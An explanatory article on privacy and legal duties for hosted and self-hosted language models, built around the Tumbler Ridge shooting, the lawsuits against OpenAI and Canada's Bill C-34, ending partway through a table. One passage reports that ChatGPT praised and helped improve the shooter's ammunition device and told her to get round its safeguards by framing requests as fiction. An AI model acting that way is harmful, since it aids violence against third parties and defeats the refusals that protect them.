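# Self-Hosted and Hosted Language Models: Privacy and the Duty to Monitor

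## Who runs the model and who can read the conversation

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Its behaviour depends on a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer produces by training the program on examples. Running the trained model to get an answer is called *inference*. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights of their model, making it an *open-weight model* that anybody can download and run.

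Inference always happens on some particular machine, and somebody operates that machine. A company that operates it for other people is a *host*, and the model is then a *hosted model*, whether its weights are open or closed. If the person or organisation using the model controls the hardware, the model is *self-hosted*, and a self-hosted model on an individual's own device is a *local model*. The distinction matters for privacy because a model can ordinarily work only on readable text. Encryption protects a prompt while it crosses the internet, much as it protects a card number, but the machine at the far end has to undo the encryption before inference can start. (Some hosts now use special hardware that keeps the text sealed even from themselves, an arrangement known as encrypted inference.)

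Most hosts can read what their users write, while a person who runs a model on a disconnected laptop writes in private. Should a company that can read conversations have to search them for signs of danger, report what it finds to the police, and answer in court when someone gets hurt? Should a person who runs the same model at home have comparable duties? The answers depend largely on who can see and do what, and the division into hosted and self-hosted is too coarse to show this.

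### One prompt on five machines

A man might type a long account of a quarrel with his brother into Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google with about 31 billion parameters, and ask for advice. His account ends with a sentence that could be a threat or just anger.

He might run it on his own laptop with the network switched off. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes the software that makes this possible, a free program called llama.cpp on which the popular applications Ollama and LM Studio both rely. It loads the weights into memory and streams them to the processor once for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of the answer. The only plaintext is on the laptop, and so is the only log, if the application saves a chat history to disk. A housemate or a detective with the laptop in hand may therefore still be able to read the conversation.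 The man can alter or delete the model, but Google cannot. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that a developer that publishes weights gives up both its view of what users do and its power to take the model back. *Open at the Edge* adds that he still depends on hardware makers and on whoever distributes models and software, such as Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that llama.cpp's founding team joined in February 2026. That dependence matters when he wants a new model or an update, but no one can take away the model he already has without taking the laptop.

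Suppose instead that he rents a server by the hour from a cloud company and installs the same software and weights on it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts this as self-hosting too, and in most respects it is, because he chooses the model, he decides whether to keep logs, and Google learns no more than before. But the prompt now leaves his home and is held as plaintext in the memory of a machine that someone else owns. The cloud company sells computing time and has no obvious reason to look at his conversation, but its engineers control the physical machine and the software that divides it among tenants, so in principle they could copy the disk or the memory. The company can also end the rental, which would immediately cut off his access to the model, though he could move the weights to a competitor the next day.

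Self-hosting of this kind is not necessarily private. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned all of IPv4, the older and still dominant internet address system, daily from February 2025 to February 2026, looking for Ollama servers that would respond to anyone. They found 152,137 addresses over the year and about 13,000 on an average day, and the five networks with the most of them all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Ollama's interface has no built-in password. A standard installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the official version for Docker, a system for packaging software, accepts them from the network, and many tutorials tell users to allow this. Anyone who finds such a server can run prompts on it and can add or delete models. That access alone does not reveal the owner's old conversations, but the software's known security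 flaws include one that discloses files. For the five flaws that the researchers tracked, fewer than 3% of vulnerable addresses were ever upgraded in place. The study shows that thousands of "self-hosted" models run in commercial data centres where anyone can use them. It does not show how many people run models at home, because the scan could not detect a laptop that accepts only local connections.

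The man might also type his message at work, where the IT department runs Gemma on a machine in the basement. The company is self-hosting the model, since no outside firm handles the text, but the man is using a model hosted by his employer. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *data residency*, which means that the text stays within an approved place, from *execution confidentiality*, which means that the people who operate the machine cannot read the text during inference. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues work for XDC Network and are promoting their own distributed computing scheme, which is a reason for caution about their economics, but the privacy distinction doesn't depend on that scheme. A server in the basement gives the employer residency but gives the employee no confidentiality from the administrators, who can log each prompt, probably next to the name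 on his company login. They can also swap the model for another, put a filter in front of it, or close his account.

A company that had no part in making a model can also run it for the public. DuckDuckGo, the search company, offers Google's Gemma 4 31B in its chat service Duck.ai, and a firm named Tinfoil does the inference on its own servers. Google has no role in the conversation, and Tinfoil cannot read the prompts because it uses sealed hardware. Ollama, which also runs models in the cloud, can read its users' prompts. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Ollama processes cloud prompts on its servers, keeps them no longer than the request takes, and does not train models on them, but it can revise the policy. It also reserves the right to disclose users' information over potential threats to anyone's safety. A host that can read prompts could log them. It also chooses which version of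 the model to run and can shut a user out, though the user can then find another host for the same weights or run them on his own laptop.

When someone uses a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, on the developer's own chat service, one company trains the model, runs it and supplies the application. The company receives the conversation in plaintext, and if the service can show the user last month's conversations, the company must have kept them. It can replace the model at any time, have a second program check each message, stop an answer partway through, or close the account. A user who loses their account cannot run the model elsewhere, because they never had the weights.

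### What fits at home, and what leaves it

Open-weight models may still run on someone else's computers, as the Duck.ai example shows, and size is a large part of the reason. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight data-centre graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the server. Very few people will run that at home. The rest will use it through a host, which can ordinarily read their prompts just as it could with a closed model.

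What does fit at home depends mainly on memory, and a rough estimate takes two steps. Multiply the number of parameters by the bytes that each one occupies, then add working memory. At its original precision Gemma 4 31B uses two bytes per parameter, or 62 GB in all, too much for most laptops. Quantization, which means rounding each parameter so that it takes fewer bits, can bring this down to 4 bits, or half a byte. Solaiman and colleagues give about 20% as the usual allowance for working memory, so:

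31 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 15.5 GB

15.5 GB × 1.2 = 18.6 GB

Google lists 17.5 GB for the same case, probably because one figure uses decimal gigabytes and the other binary. Either way, a good laptop with 32 GB of memory can run the model. Long conversations need more memory because the program stores intermediate results for every token so far. For the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B at 4 bits, the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 16.2 GB before the conversation begins and another 1.4 GB at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, the total is 61 GB, according to the University of Virginia's *GPU Memory Requirements*.

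Models of this size have become capable. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab published an open-weight model with 26.4 billion parameters that takes up about 20 GB. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model solved 48.2% of the tasks on a demanding programming test, and that researchers ran it offline on a MacBook Pro during a flight, where it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. A Hugging Face community article, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a more expensive machine, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on a general index of ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026 with no increase in memory. The later model fits only after drastic quantization, down to around 2 bits for many of its weights, which can reduce its quality. The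 research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them too big for any laptop, trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026. It is now hard to argue that private use can be left alone because home models are too weak to matter, though that argument was reasonable in 2024.

Small models still know fewer facts than large ones. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges this weakness in its own model and compensates with web search and other tools. Web search makes a local model less private, because the model writes queries based on the conversation and sends them over the network. The account of the quarrel stays on the laptop, but a query such as "restraining order against a brother" goes to a search provider, along with any other details the model included. Any other tool that connects to an outside service, such as a calendar or an email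 account, also sends data off the machine.

"Local" software can also send data for reasons unrelated to the model. LM Studio (2026) promises in its privacy policy that local users' messages, chat histories and documents never leave the device. The application does contact the company to check for updates, which reveals its version, the operating system and the internet address, and it sends the company the user's searches for models, without a name attached. Prompts sent to its paid cloud features (web search and cloud models) also leave the device. Ollama's policy lets the company collect some usage data, such as the number of requests, but never the content of a local prompt. None of this would reveal anything about the brother, though it might reveal that somebody at a certain address uses a language model a good deal.

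According to Ollama's documentation, the same application and command line can run a model on the user's hardware or on Ollama's servers, which host the larger models. Using the servers requires an account, and users can disable the cloud features. But someone who assumes that Ollama is always private could switch from a local model to a hosted one by choosing a different name from a list. The brand of the software is therefore poor evidence of who can read a conversation. That depends on where the model processed the particular prompt and what data the tools sent out in the process.

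### Four obligations that people often merge

People who say that an AI company "should have done something" about a dangerous user may mean any of four obligations. Each requires something different, and a law can impose one without the others.

A *duty to monitor* is a legal obligation to look through users' conversations for signs of harm. It requires access to plaintext and affects every user, because a host cannot find the one alarming conversation without having software or staff examine the harmless ones. A *duty to report* is an obligation to tell an authority about something already found. It can exist without a duty to look, so a host that never searches may still have to report what it learns from a user complaint. A *duty to warn* comes from negligence law, the law on carelessly caused harm, and obliges someone who knows of a danger to alert the threatened person or the police.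 There is usually no list of the dangers that require a warning. A court decides afterwards, based on what the defendant knew and what a reasonable person would have done with that knowledge. The obligation to *design safely* falls on the people who build a model or product, and it applies before anyone uses it. They might train the model not to help plan an assault, or have the application show a crisis line when a message mentions suicide.

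In the quarrel, monitoring means that the host's software scans every user's messages and flags this one. Reporting means that the host sends it to the police, if the law requires it to report threats. Warning could mean that someone phones the brother. Safe design means that the model answers in a way that calms the man and gives him nothing he could use.

Only safe design carries over straightforwardly to a model running on a disconnected laptop. The model's trained habits are part of the weights, so they come with the download and work without anyone else reading the conversation. But NTIA points out that users can strip such safeguards from an open model with some further training and then distribute the altered version. The filters that a host runs alongside a model are not included in the download. A local model also has no second party to monitor it. A duty to monitor would have to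 fall on the user, who already knows what he wrote, or on the makers of the software, who would have to build in a channel for sending his conversations out and so end the arrangement that keeps them on his machine.

### Four grounds for treating a host differently

A law that demands more of a host than of a private user needs a justification, and there are at least four possible ones. Readers can test a statute or judgment against each by asking whether the rule in fact rests on that justification and whether the justification fits the facts.

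A host may learn that a user is dangerous, and it seems wrong for someone who knows of a danger to do nothing about it. But it is hard to define what counts as knowing. If a program flagged the message about the brother and no employee opened the file, it is unclear whether the company knew. A host that handles plaintext for a few seconds and then discards it has had access to everything but may know nothing. A rule that attaches duties only to actual knowledge also rewards hosts for not looking, while a rule that attaches them to what a host *could* have known is close to a duty to monitor.

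The most developed argument bases responsibility on control. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, notes that people, not the model, decide what data it can reach, which tools it can use, and whether it may act without approval. They make these decisions at different stages, and the decisions determine whether a given harm is possible, so the essay argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant decision. With a closed hosted model, one company makes most of these decisions. With open weights, several parties make them. The developer is responsible for training, testing and release, and the site that distributes the weights is responsible for what it discloses about their origin and for checking the files. The builder of a product is responsible for what the system can reach and what it logs,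 and the user is responsible for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for the crash.

The author places himself "firmly in the open-weights camp", and the principle suits that camp because it moves much of the responsibility away from the publisher of the weights. He accepts one real difficulty, that publication cannot be undone. For a model that made mass killing much easier, release might be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence both that the model would make such a catastrophe much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than send people elsewhere for the same thing.

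The essay leaves other difficulties open. Control comes in degrees, and the principle does not specify how much is enough. The company that rents out the server can switch it off at any time but normally does not know what is running on it. It has plenty of control in one sense, but it would be odd to hold it responsible for the quarrel on that basis alone. A host can also choose to set up its systems so that it cannot read or stop a conversation, and someone then has to decide whether it has shed a responsibility or breached one. The principle also does not specify which of the four obligations a person in control should bear. For example, control over training is a good reason to require safe design but a weak reason to require anyone to call the police.

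A host may also owe more because it offers a service to the public. Businesses that serve the public commonly have duties that people do not have at home, and a company that profits from a million conversations can spread the cost of some precautions across them. This reason clearly separates a public chat service from a model on a personal laptop, but it is harder to apply to cases in between. An employer that runs a model for its staff serves other people but not the public. The owner of an exposed Ollama server is not offering a service, although anyone can use the server.

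The remaining ground is how intrusive it is to monitor a person at home. Enforcing a duty to monitor on local models would require software on a private computer that reads what its owner types, including drafts he never meant anyone else to see. Many people who would accept a chat company scanning its own servers would find that intolerable. But the man who used the chat service probably typed his message at home too, so if the home deserves protection, he has as good a claim to it as the laptop's owner. His claim is weaker if what matters is that he gave his words to a company, but that would also weaken the claim of the man with the rented server, who gave his words to a company even though he had every reason to think of them as still his own.

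## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a host that saw warning signs and did not tell the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. Eight months earlier OpenAI, which develops and hosts ChatGPT, had flagged her account. Its staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it without telling the police.

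Employees of the host read the conversations, so the case is a fairly direct test of the idea that someone who knows of a danger should do something about it. Many disputes about hosts are instead about what a company could have known.

### Eight months between the flag and the attack

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account, but it saw no "credible and imminent planning" and made no referral, according to a letter from Ann O’Leary, its vice-president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026).

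The two sides disagree about how OpenAI reached that decision. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). In complaints filed in September, some plaintiffs add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. They plead this "on information and belief", meaning that they expect to prove it but cannot yet show it directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and that the investigators report to Kwon himself. His denial, as Bond quotes it, addresses who decided and why, but not whether reviewers wanted to call the police.

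After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed her, and O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. The ban may have made matters slightly worse in one respect, because nobody connected her later messages with the file that reviewers had already read.

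CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* reported that OpenAI told the police about her only after the killings. The company also told them about the second account when it found it. The June 2025 ban was public by the evening of 20 February, North American time, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) appeared. Federal ministers met OpenAI's executives in Ottawa on 24 February. In the spring, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

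### How the referral threshold changed

In June 2025, OpenAI would contact the police only over an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). A user can describe shootings for days without mentioning a school or a date, and a reviewer who applies this standard literally will find no imminent risk.

By the time of O'Leary's letter, on 26 February 2026, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", and reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new criteria, but she did not say exactly when they changed. If they changed before 10 February, the account already met the new standard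 by then, and nobody reviewed it again. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that on 5 March Solomon asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year to decide whether to refer it to the RCMP, Canada's national police.

O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is almost the same as in 2025. OpenAI had barely changed its published standard, but had changed how it applied the standard enough to reverse the decision in this case. An outsider who read only the published rule could not have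 known this.

The changes OpenAI announced on 30 October mostly concern how ChatGPT answers, so they belong to safe design more than to referral. ChatGPT will withhold practical weapons information from users it predicts are under 18, even when they show no violent intent. It will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), and will be able to end conversations in which someone is fixating on violence. OpenAI also disclosed making over 200 police referrals between July and September. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) pointed out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is a rise or how many of the referrals concerned a real danger. A fuller Community Safety Report is due in 2027, according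 to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

### The claims in California

Forty-one lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman are before Judge Corley, a federal judge in northern California. Seven families sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school sued in September. British Columbia sued later that month, after OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The local school district is also suing.

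The plaintiffs' main claim is negligence, so they have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that its failure caused the deaths and injuries. The duty is the difficult part, because American law does not normally hold people responsible for stopping someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman moved to dismiss every suit, arguing among other things that they had no duty to warn the police. OpenAI makes the same argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. There it can also argue that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge suits, because OpenAI's staff had read and banned the shooter's account.

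Causation may be nearly as difficult, because the plaintiffs need to show that a call to the RCMP in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack the following February. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked in September for the cases to be moved to British Columbia, arguing that they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI could use the same list to argue that others also had chances to intervene. The plaintiffs opposed the move, arguing that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California and that British Columbia's wrongful-death law would let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

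By *failure to warn*, the plaintiffs mean that OpenAI should have warned the police about a user. In product law the phrase usually means that a manufacturer should have warned its customers about the product, which is what Florida alleged in its own suit against OpenAI in June. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reported that Judge Seeborg, in another wrongful-death suit against the company, observed that such theories depend on the particular risks a defendant knew of, and that those may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He made the remark in refusing to pause that case for parallel state proceedings, so he did not rule on whether OpenAI owed a duty.

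The April plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of *aiding and abetting* the shooting, which ordinarily requires that the helper knew of the wrong and substantially assisted it. OpenAI knew about the June 2025 conversations but says it did not know about the second account. The plaintiffs would have to tie the assistance to what OpenAI knew in June, or persuade a court that a company knows whatever its software has processed, which would be a large step.

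The complaint about *ChatGPT's own answers* is closest to a claim of product defect. Citing unnamed sources, the American magazine Mother Jones reported in November that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the shooter made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fiction. Judge Corley has said that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

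OpenAI argues in reply that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same protection under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, as books and video games. Judge Conway, in Florida, considered this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a boy who killed himself after using a companion chatbot. In May 2025 she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, and she let the case continue. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises her analysis as cursory in its summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and her decision does not bind a court in California. Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the defence applies only to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It does not settle whether employees should have phoned the police after reading the account, because that question concerns their conduct.

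According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, a woman suing OpenAI over a campaign of harassment and threats alleges another theory, *negligent entrustment*. The textbook example is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. The theory would suit a case in which a host knowingly let a dangerous user back in. It is harder to apply to Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI says it never recognised the second account as the shooter's.

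As of 5 December, press reports showed no decision on the motions to dismiss. On 3 December, Judge Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the passages on weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The logs should show how specific the shooter's messages were in June 2025, and much of the negligence case depends on that.

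### Does the rule for therapists fit a chatbot host?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, has tried to derive the missing duty from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the best-known American case on warning about someone else's violence. Lior (2026) recounts the facts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police and asked them to confine him. The police found him rational and released him after making him promise to stay away from her. He then killed her, and her parents sued.

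The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to others must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. California passed a version of the rule into law in 1985. Therapists there can now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty of this kind and 17 that allow but do not require a therapist to disclose a threat.

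OpenAI responds to Stacey that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That reading of the statute is hard to fault. But the court created the duty before the statute existed, basing it on the relationship between therapist and patient, and Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some of its users. The problem with his argument is that the duty would depend on how each user treats the chatbot, so someone who asks about tax one day and his marriage the next would move in and out of a therapeutic relationship without any notice.

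The plaintiffs have a better argument based on what OpenAI's staff did. Reviewers examined the account specifically to decide whether to refer it to the police, and the plaintiffs say two of them decided that it should be referred. That resembles a therapist who "determines" that a patient is dangerous. The father in *Gavalas v. Google*, who is suing over his son's suicide, alleges much less. As Lior presents his case on this point, the son's account drew 38 flags in five weeks and Google never restricted it. A software flag is weaker evidence that a company knew of a danger than an employee's recommendation to call the police.

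The rule fits less well in other respects. Therapists train for years and meet their patients, yet they still predict violence badly, as Lior notes. A content reviewer sees only text from a stranger. Poddar's victim was also easy to identify, whereas nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that Van Rootselaar named anyone in June 2025. If she wrote only about shootings in general, OpenAI could have told the police but would probably have had no identifiable victim to warn.

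Lior thinks a duty to warn is in one way easier to justify for technology companies than for therapists. A therapist who gives a warning breaks a strong promise of confidentiality, while companies make weaker promises, so their warnings are a smaller breach. This seems to overlook the many people who confide in a chatbot because nobody else is listening, and it would be odd if a company's poor privacy terms gave the state a stronger claim to what they say. Her argument works better against a company that already reads flagged chats for its own purposes and then cites privacy as a reason not to act on them.

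The facts of *Tarasoff* are also a reason not to expect too much from a referral. The clinicians did tell the police, which OpenAI failed to do, but Tarasoff still died.

### The same user with a downloaded model

If Van Rootselaar had downloaded an open-weight model in June 2025 and typed the same messages into it on a disconnected laptop, no company would have flagged or read them, and the model's developer would not have known she existed. The table compares the claims against OpenAI with those the same plaintiffs could bring against that developer.

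| Claim | OpenAI, as host | Developer of the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to tell the police | Staff read the account; duty and causation in dispute | Fails, because the developer knew nothing about her |
| Letting a banned user return | Arguable, though OpenAI says it did not recognise her | Fails, because there is no account to close |
| Aiding and abetting | Difficult, because of what OpenAI knew and when | Fails for lack of knowledge |
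| Defective or careless design | Open, with a free-speech defence pending | Possible, with further obstacles |
| Failure to warn users about the product | Possible in principle | Possible in principle, but a warning would hardly have stopped her |

The design claim still applies to a downloaded model because it does not require the developer to know about a particular user. If a model helps a teenager improve a weapon, or shows her how to get around its refusals, it does so because of how the developer trained it, and the downloaded model retains that training. A developer can foresee that someone among millions of users will plan a shooting, even if it cannot foresee who. The claim also fits the dri.es essay's principle that responsibility follows control, since the developer controlled the training but nothing afterwards.

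But the plaintiffs would first have to establish which model she used. It might be the original, a copy compressed by a volunteer, or a version with its safeguards removed, which NTIA notes that users can do. Manufacturers generally have a defence when someone has substantially altered their product after its release. The plaintiffs could reply that everybody in the field knows how easily people remove the safeguards, so the developer should have expected it. The dispute would then be about whether releasing weights with removable safeguards is itself careless, and a court that accepted the plaintiffs' argument would put nearly every publisher of a capable open model at risk of liability.

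It is also unclear whether a free file of model weights is a "product". Strict product liability, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness, developed around businesses that sell things. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from the plaintiff's side in *Garcia*, describes the core issue as whether the language model behind the chatbot is a defective product. *Garcia*, *Gavalas* and the suits against OpenAI all concern chatbots that companies ran for the public, so a ruling on such a service would not settle the liability of someone who only publishes weights. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

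The developer might have a stronger free-speech defence than OpenAI, because posting a file for anyone to download looks more like publishing a book than running a chat service does. Like any defendant in such a case, the developer would also argue that the shooter's deliberate crime caused the deaths.

Self-hosting would also affect the evidence. The California plaintiffs can argue about ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI kept them. With a local model, the only record would be on the shooter's laptop, if the application saved one, and the police would probably have it. If the user deleted her history before the attack, the families might be unable to show that the model had produced anything harmful.

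So the families of people killed by the user of a local model would have a weaker case, against a defendant less directly involved in the deaths. This is a real drawback of private inference, though the families would be in roughly the same position if the killer had learned the same things from a library book.

### Should the law require hosts to report threats?

The court's decision on negligence will concern one company's past conduct, but a statute could set out in advance when every host must call the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, asked for national rules on this soon after the shooting, and Canada's Bill C-34 would impose its own duties on internet services.

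The case for a legal duty to report begins with the fact that companies now decide for themselves when to tell the police. OpenAI wrote the threshold, applied it, changed it, and said afterwards that it would have reported the user under the new one. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems are the ones who make money from them. The allegation about Lehane may prove false, but a company has commercial reasons to avoid both headlines about a dangerous user and a reputation for informing on its customers. A legal threshold would remove some of that discretion, and it would apply equally to competitors that would rather not look closely. American law already requires hosts to report child abuse material they find, although that rule is easier to apply because a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image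 from the image alone.

A threat is different because its meaning depends on things the reviewer cannot see. The same paragraph might come from a novelist, a frightened former partner repeating what someone said to her, or a boy trying to shock a chatbot. Geist, who argues against compulsory reporting, warns that a low threshold would expose users to police investigations "or worse". He adds that the same logic would apply to the emails, text messages and stored documents that technology companies carry, so a rule for chatbots would presumably extend to virtually everything people write. He would first require companies to publish their escalation standards and annual totals of their disclosures to the police, then let government develop uniform requirements if the standards turn out too strict. OpenAI's bare figure of 200 referrals falls well short of what he proposes.

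People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police might see their conversations. Some of them will have violent thoughts they do not want to act on, and a chatbot's answer might have calmed them or led them to see a doctor. Nobody seems to know how large this effect would be, and the sources on both sides contain no measurements of it. Users could instead become more willing to confide if a few well-publicised referrals prevented attacks and they came to accept the practice. But anyone who wants to hide can now move to a local model, and the people most worried about the police have the most reason to do so.

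How many innocent people would a reporting rule catch? OpenAI's figures give no way to work this out, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Assume that:

- 500 million people use a chatbot in a year (O'Leary wrote of "hundreds of millions");
- 50 of them will carry out a mass attack and write about it beforehand;
- the software flags 90% of those 50, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others.

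The software then flags 45 future attackers and about 500,000 other people:

500,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 11,100 innocent users for each real attacker

The software in this example is very accurate by ordinary standards, but attackers are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 100, the ratio would be about 111,000 to one.

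Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and keep 80% of the attackers flagged, 5,000 innocent people and 36 attackers remain, or about 139 innocent people for each attacker. Reviewers would have to read some 1,370 flagged accounts every day to do this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to read. A penalty for missed threats would make the problem worse, because hosts would pass doubtful cases to the police, who know even less about the user than the reviewers do.

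The number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one depends heavily on what the rule covers. If it covered any serious violence, and 50,000 users were going to commit some, the first flag would catch about 11 innocent people for each guilty one at the same error rates. The error rates would probably be worse, because an ordinary assault gives less warning than a planned massacre. Some of the innocent people would be in crisis and might be glad of help, though perhaps not from an armed officer. One can reasonably think that 139 tactful visits are worth it to stop a school shooting, or that 139 frightened families are too many when the police may not be able to stop it anyway. On either view, there are too many false alarms to send software flags straight to the police.

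A narrower rule would require a referral only after a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is credible. If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, that rule would have covered the account in June 2025 and required no more scanning than OpenAI was already doing. Lior also favours a narrow duty, tied to conversations that automated systems have flagged. But the reviewer rule, like any duty based on actual knowledge, rewards a host for not looking, in this case for employing no reviewers, and a law that closed this gap would face all of Geist's objections to surveillance. Lior expects courts to refuse to reward wilful blindness. They might well refuse to reward a company that switched off its classifiers the week after a judgment, but that seems less likely for one that had never been able to read its users' chats.

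## Canada's Bill C-34: duties that attach to an internet service

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, mostly avoids rewarding hosts for not looking at chats, because its duties depend on the type of service and its number of users. Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced the bill on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws respond after harm has happened and that very little requires online services to prevent it. Most of the bill deals with social media, and its best-known proposal would keep children under 16 from having accounts. It also has a division on chatbots, and an Epoch Times article describes the bill as the first federal legislation to put legal obligations on the companies that run them.

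### Which chatbots the bill covers

Section 2 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the text as introduced, defines a *chatbot service* as an artificial intelligence system that meets all of these conditions:

- It communicates over the internet.
- It is available on a website, or through an application, that is publicly accessible in Canada.
- It replies conversationally in ordinary language, and its replies are adaptive and human-like.
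- Someone could use it, over several exchanges or sessions, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship.
- Neither its developer nor its operator has fully determined its replies in advance.

Almost any current chat model can hold an unscripted conversation, whether it runs in a data centre or on a laptop. Although the bill's examples for the relationship condition are friendship, intimacy and therapeutic support, Geist (2026) points out in *Everything All At Once* that the test is what a system is capable of, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet it, even for users who only want help with a spreadsheet. Cabinet can exclude systems that "exclusively" serve a purpose named in regulations. A bank's customer-service bot might qualify, but a general assistant has no exclusive purpose. The internet and public-access conditions are therefore almost all that separates hosted models from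 local ones, and the bill defines neither phrase.

A chatbot service has to carry out the main duties only if it is also *regulated* under section 7. A service is regulated if it has at least a "significant" number of users, which Cabinet will set by regulation. Cabinet can also designate a smaller service if it concludes that the service poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Cabinet has not yet set the number or decided how to count users. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, concludes that nobody will know the precise scope until draft regulations appear.

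### Five examples

| Example | Over the internet? | Publicly accessible? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
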